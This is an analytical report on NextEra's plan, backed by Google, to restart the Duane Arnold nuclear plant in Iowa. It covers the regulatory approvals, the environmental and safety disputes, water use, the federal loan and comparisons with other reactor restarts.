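Much of the early coverage followed the companies' account closely. World Nuclear News' *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration* quoted most of Google's blog post, listed its other nuclear investments and raised no doubts. ESG Today's *Google, NextEra Sign Deal to Restart U.S. Nuclear Plant* related the contract to Google's clean energy purchases and mentioned a 12% cut in data center emissions in 2024. Progress slowed in 2025, when Google's electricity-related emissions fell only 3%.

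Utility Dive, writing for the power industry, focused more on NextEra's prospects. It noted that a restart in late 2028, which Ketchum thought possible, would be earlier than some analysts had expected. Marshall presented the deal as evidence that AI was reviving the nuclear industry, a priority of the Trump administration, and mentioned environmentalists' concerns about the plant's age and waste.

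CUNY's article, published two weeks later, contained the most criticism. Wamsted warned that if the AI boom ended, power companies would be left with plants nobody needed and would turn to ordinary customers to pay for them. This risk is serious where a regulated utility builds for data centers. It is smaller at Duane Arnold, because NextEra plans to sell the power under long contracts and Google has agreed to buy 92% of it. How well that protects Iowans depends on what Google would owe if it left early, which the companies have not disclosed.

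Daniel Kammen, an energy scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the real shortage was in grid infrastructure, and that companies could build data centers near renewable plants with storage on site. Ketchum partly agrees. He told investors that batteries take 16 to 18 months to build and that solar power and storage can supply a data center's first stages. Replacing a reactor with solar power and storage is harder. CUNY mentions a group of NextEra projects for Google in Nebraska with 680 MWh of battery storage. That storage could replace Google's 565 MW share of Duane Arnold for about 70 minutes, but a calm spell can last for days.

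Wallace Taylor, a Linn County lawyer and legal chair of the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter, disputed that nuclear power is clean, because it uses a finite fuel and leaves radioactive waste. Google's goal covers only carbon emissions, which a running reactor does not produce. The waste is a real problem, but an hourly measure of carbon does not include it.

Taylor also objected that county rules allowed the plant within 200 feet of neighboring property, although emergency planners work with a radius of ten miles. NextEra spokesman Bill Orlove replied that the company would update its emergency plans with lessons from its other reactors. CUNY also cited figures from the Radiation and Public Health Project, a nonprofit, showing that cancer incidence, infant deaths and premature births had risen in Linn County after decades of the plant's operation. These trends cannot show that the reactor caused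 the increases, because many other things that affect health changed over the same period.

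## State approval, federal financing and nuclear licensing in 2026

The contract with Google gave NextEra a buyer for the plant's power, but NextEra also needed government approval to run the plant. Linn County had to rezone the site, the state had to certify the plant, and the NRC had to restore the reactor's authority to operate. By early December 2026, the county and state had given their approvals and the Department of Energy had closed a large loan, but the NRC had not authorized operation.

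| Approval | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver to keep the grid connection | FERC | Granted August 2025 |
| Zoning for nuclear generation | Linn County | Approved January 2026 |
| Transfer of the cooperatives' license shares | NRC | Approved March 2026 |
| Generating certificate | Iowa Utilities Commission | Granted June 2026 |
| Loan of up to $1.9 billion | Department of Energy | Closed September 2026 |
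| Final interconnection agreement | MISO | Pending in June 2026 |
| Environmental assessment | NRC | Draft issued July 2026, final version planned by the end of the year |
| Exemption and license amendments | NRC | Under review, decision planned by January 29, 2028 |
| Wastewater permit for an operating plant | Iowa Department of Natural Resources | NextEra expects it in 2028 |
| License renewal beyond February 2034 | NRC | NextEra intends to apply |

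### Residents' questions about water

The Iowa Utilities Commission, which issues permits for large power plants, held a public meeting in Cedar Rapids on November 13, 2025. About 60 people came, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Benefits, concerns raised at public information meeting on proposed Duane Arnold restart*. Speakers for local business and the electrical workers' union welcomed the jobs. NextEra's officials cited a report by Strategic Economic Research as the source of their economic forecasts. The October release had given no source for them.

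Rich Patterson, the retired director of a Cedar Rapids nature center, asked how much water the plant and Google's data center would together take from the Cedar River in a drought like the one in 1988. Another resident asked about the aquifer. NextEra's licensing manager, Mike Davis, replied that the plant's cooling water comes only from the river and that some internal processes use much smaller amounts of well water.

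Before it closed, the plant took about 16 million gallons of water a day from the river to cool its steam cycle and consumed nearly 12 million, mostly through evaporation. It also pumped about 2.1 million gallons a day from its wells, roughly 90% of it for air cooling, according to the NRC. NextEra expects the new cooling towers to use about as much river water as before.

The NRC's staff compared this consumption with the river's dry-period flow, defined as the flow that the river exceeds 90% of the time. The plant would consume about 2.5% of that flow. Google's proposed Palo campus would use another 10 to 14 million gallons a day. If all of that water came from the river and none returned, the plant and the campus together would consume about 5%. The share would be higher in a severe drought, and this estimate excludes the Cedar Rapids data center.

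NextEra had a permit to release water from a nearby reservoir when the river was low, but never used it and let it expire in 2024. Billingham reported in October 2026 that Google had agreed to fund a regional study, which could give Patterson a fuller answer.

### The county rezoning and the state certificate

In January 2026, Linn County's supervisors rezoned the 393-acre plant site from agricultural use to a new category for nuclear power. NextEra also needed a generating certificate (formally a certificate of public convenience, use and necessity), which Iowa requires to build and operate a large power plant. It had applied to the Iowa Utilities Commission for one in October 2025.

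The main opponent in the state case was Beyond Nuclear, a Maryland group that campaigns to replace nuclear power with renewable energy. In its petition to take part, Beyond Nuclear (2026) told the commission that it had more than 12,000 members, including some in Iowa and a few within ten miles of the plant. According to Beyond Nuclear's *IUC intervention against Duane Arnold restart*, NextEra argued that the group had no legal standing, and the group's lawyer, Wallace Taylor of the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter, filed a reply and an affidavit. The commission admitted the group on January 26.

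Iowa law has long set three conditions for a certificate. The plant must fit the state's energy and economic development policies without harming reliable electric service. The applicant must be willing to follow the certificate's terms. The plant must make reasonable use of land, air and water, given the available technology and the economics of the alternatives.

The commission granted the certificate on June 18, 2026, and required NextEra to file further information, including updates on the final interconnection agreement and the NRC's licensing process. The certificate does not replace the NRC's permission to run the reactor.

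Taylor told Corridor Business Journal that the commission had "picked and chose" among statutes to reach the result it wanted. He said it had ignored laws that favor renewable energy and relied on one that was meant for renewables. He also said the commission had persuaded lawmakers to add nuclear power to the state's list of preferred energy sources. If the legislature did so, the commission was entitled to apply the amended law, so part of Taylor's complaint is about the legislature's choice.

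He also argued that state law requires new plants to provide adequate, cost-efficient power to Iowa consumers, while Duane Arnold would supply "just" Google. In fact, CIPCO's rural members will receive 8% of the output, and Google's data centers are also consumers in Iowa. But Google will buy the other 92% at a price that neither it nor NextEra has disclosed. The two companies have promised that other customers will not pay for Google's power, but that does not show that the power is cost-efficient.

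Taylor expected Beyond Nuclear to ask the commission to reconsider. It is unclear whether the group did so, or how the commission ruled. Courts can also review the commission's decisions, as the Iowa Utilities Commission notes in a presentation on its role in nuclear projects.

### The 2020 storm as a safety argument

Beyond Nuclear based much of its safety case on the 2020 derecho, which left the plant relying on emergency diesel generators to run its safety systems. The group's *Duane Arnold* (2026) states that the NRC later admitted a risk of "around 1%" that the reactor core would melt, and that this risk was 100 to 10,000 times too high.

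The NRC's own estimate of the probability of core damage is lower, at 1 in 1,250 (Hunter, 2021, *Final ASP Analysis*). The two figures differ because only the lower one counts "FLEX" equipment, the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. An expert quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later* put the risk at nearly 1% without this equipment and 1 in 1,250 with it. Beyond Nuclear reports that the storm also damaged the plant's FLEX facility, which gives it a reason to doubt the lower figure.

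But the group's comparison with accepted limits is misleading. Those limits apply to the chance of core damage in a year, which allows for the likelihood that nothing goes wrong, while 1 in 1,250 is the chance of core damage once the storm had hit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) acknowledged that the probability was high but concluded that the plant had kept its safety margins. The emergency systems still worked after the storm, and the agency found no violations (*Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*).

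In its 2026 draft environmental assessment, the NRC puts the annual risk of core damage from high winds and tornadoes at about 1 in 7 million, unchanged since 2010. That is consistent with the 2021 analysis only if a storm as dangerous as the 2020 derecho strikes less than once in about 5,700 years. The wind figure may exclude such storms, because analysts can count them under loss of outside power instead. Either way, the figure gives little reassurance about storms like the derecho.

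NRC officials said in April 2026 that they were evaluating the derecho's effects and that NextEra had proposed modifications in response. The construction plans include a new FLEX building and emergency diesel generators.

Beyond Nuclear also points out that Duane Arnold has the same basic design as the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. Since 2019, NRC rules have required operating plants to have plans for keeping fuel cool during disasters worse than those they were designed for. Duane Arnold would have to meet this requirement again if it restarted.

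### How a closed reactor regains permission to operate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no set procedure for restarting a closed reactor, so NextEra is using existing rules. The company has asked for a one-time exemption to withdraw the 2020 certifications that ended its authority to run the reactor.

The company has also asked for license amendments that would restore three sets of requirements for an operating plant:

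- the technical specifications, which set the conditions for running the reactor safely
- the security plan
- the emergency plan

NextEra filed the last of these requests on January 30, 2026. If the NRC approves them all, the exemption and amendments will take effect on the same day, and the plant will legally be an operating reactor again. It will still have to load fuel and complete other steps before producing power. NRC staff plan to issue the approvals by January 29, 2028, if they conclude that the plant can restart safely, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Duane Arnold licensing bundle could be issued by January 2028*.

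At the April meeting where NRC officials gave that date, Taylor called the approach "a workaround". He argued that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the NRC's regulations provide for restarting a decommissioned reactor, and that the agency should write formal rules first. The NRC's lack of a framework supports his first point, but it does not mean the agency cannot use exemptions and amendments, which it already has the power to grant. Billy Dickson, an NRC branch chief, told the meeting that the agency's job was to ensure any restart was safe, transparent and fully compliant with its requirements.

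Opponents of the Palisades restart in Michigan have already fought a similar process. A panel of three NRC judges rejected their latest objections in June 2025, and the opponents planned to appeal, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Three-judge NRC panel denies latest Palisades challenge* (2025).

In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened a period for hearing requests on the Iowa plant. Physicians for Social Responsibility Iowa, with Taylor as one of its lawyers, filed a request on June 22. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) set oral argument for August 13, mainly on whether three of the group's five objections met the requirements for a hearing. It is unclear whether the judges had ruled by early December.

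### Inspections, repairs and new cooling towers

While the licensing staff review the documents, NRC inspectors are examining the plant's pumps, valves, piping, reactor vessel structure and radiation protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026). By mid-April the agency had published two inspection reports, on the reactor vessel and radiation protection.

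NextEra plans to finish preparing the site by the end of 2028, with about 1,000 extra workers. The work would disturb about 25 acres, nearly all of it already developed. Crews will demolish the old cooling tower basins and build new towers, which use fans to draw air through the water. NextEra had not finalized the design when the NRC published its draft assessment in July 2026.

The company also has to reconnect the plant to its switchyard. It prefers the original route for the power lines, but if it cannot get approval, it will build a new line to the south and expand the switchyard by about four acres. It also plans a training center, warehouses and a maintenance shop. Workers will dig up sections of buried pipe to check for aging.

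The reactor will need a complete load of new fuel. All the old fuel is in storage casks, and NextEra does not plan to reuse any of it.

### The environmental review

Under federal environmental law, the NRC can prepare a shorter environmental assessment if it does not know whether a project's effects will be significant. If the effects could be significant, it must write a full environmental impact statement. The agency chose the shorter review for Duane Arnold. Nuclear News reported in *NRC issues draft EA/FONSI for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) that the draft assessment came with a preliminary finding of no significant impact and that public comment opened on August 3, 2026.

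The staff relied heavily on their 2010 study for the plant's last license renewal, which already covered operation until 2034. They looked mainly at what has changed since then and at the construction work. They judged that building new power plants would usually do more environmental damage than restarting an existing one.

At the November 2025 meeting, Pamela Mackey Taylor of the Sierra Club objected that nuclear plants release tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the air and groundwater. A broken pipe under Duane Arnold's turbine building had leaked tritium into shallow groundwater. In 2016, water from one monitoring well contained nearly 300,000 picocuries of tritium per liter, about 15 times the federal limit for drinking water.

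NextEra repaired the pipe that year and pumped out contaminated water until 2022. By 2024, the highest tritium reading was 386 picocuries per liter, about 2% of the limit. The downstream well closest to the river had no detectable tritium between 2020 and 2024. The NRC staff concluded that the remaining tritium does not threaten drinking water. The leak is still a reason to inspect old buried pipes carefully.

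The assessment covers operation only until the current license expires in February 2034. NextEra will need another environmental review to renew it.

### The federal loan and the cost of the restart

On September 8, 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion to NextEra to refuel and restore the plant for its restart. Billingham (2026), in *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9B to help restart Duane Arnold*, described the loan as the last financing the plant needed.

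The loan will reduce NextEra's financing costs, according to *U.S. to Lend $1.9 Billion to Restart a Shuttered Nuclear Plant* (Plumer, 2026). The federal government can borrow at lower rates than a company and pass on much of the benefit. The department did not state the interest rate in its announcement, but each percentage point below what NextEra would otherwise pay saves $19 million a year on the full $1.9 billion. By comparison, NextEra forecasts that the plant will earn up to $330 million a year.

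In return, taxpayers take on some of the risk that the project will fail. The department closed the loan more than sixteen months before the NRC's target date for deciding whether the reactor may run. If the NRC refuses, or repairs prove too expensive, the plant may earn no income to repay what NextEra has borrowed. Google's contract reduces the risk only once the plant is running.

How much the public could lose depends on terms missing from the department's announcement, such as when NextEra can draw the money, what collateral it has pledged and whether the parent company must repay if the restart fails. A guarantee from the parent, one of the country's largest power companies, would make a loss much less likely.

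The department did not give a total cost for the restart either, and NextEra had declined to do so in October 2025. Federal law generally limits loans of this kind to 80% of a project's cost. If that limit applies here and the department expects to lend the full amount of its loan, the restart will cost at least $2.4 billion, or about $3.9 million per megawatt.

That would be expensive compared with the restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Constellation estimated would cost $1.6 billion for 835 MW, or $1.9 million per megawatt. Duane Arnold is smaller, so the cost of work that any restart requires is spread over fewer megawatts. It also needs new cooling towers. But Constellation's figure is an early estimate, and Duane Arnold's is only inferred from the loan.

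### The other two restarts

Plumer reported that no American company had returned a retired reactor to service by September 2026. The plants in Michigan and Pennsylvania are therefore the closest comparisons for Duane Arnold's schedule. The Department of Energy has helped finance both.

Palisades closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, received a $1.52 billion federal loan for the restart. The NRC restored the plant's operating status in August 2025, but workers found that its steam generators were in worse condition than expected, which delayed the project. By September 2026 Holtec had only begun the process of loading fuel and was still trying to restart the reactor before a 2027 contractual deadline.

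Palisades is a pressurized water reactor. In its steam generators, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. Those tubes can corrode and crack. Duane Arnold cannot have this problem because its water boils in the reactor itself, so it has no steam generators.

Other parts of a boiling water reactor can still deteriorate, including its pipes and the metal structures around the fuel. The steam also carries some radioactivity to the turbine, which makes repairs there more complicated. NextEra's first engineering assessment was favorable, but a closer inspection can substantially delay a restart, as it did at Palisades.

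Constellation's project has looked smoother. The company first planned to restart its Three Mile Island reactor in 2028 and later moved the target up to 2027, a date that Plumer still reported in September 2026.

If the NRC approves Duane Arnold's restart on the last day of its planned schedule, NextEra will have fourteen months to finish the work and meet its target of starting the reactor before the end of March 2029. Palisades still had not restarted more than a year after it was authorized to operate. A similar delay in Iowa could push the restart well past NextEra's target, although the grid waiver gives the company until the end of 2029.
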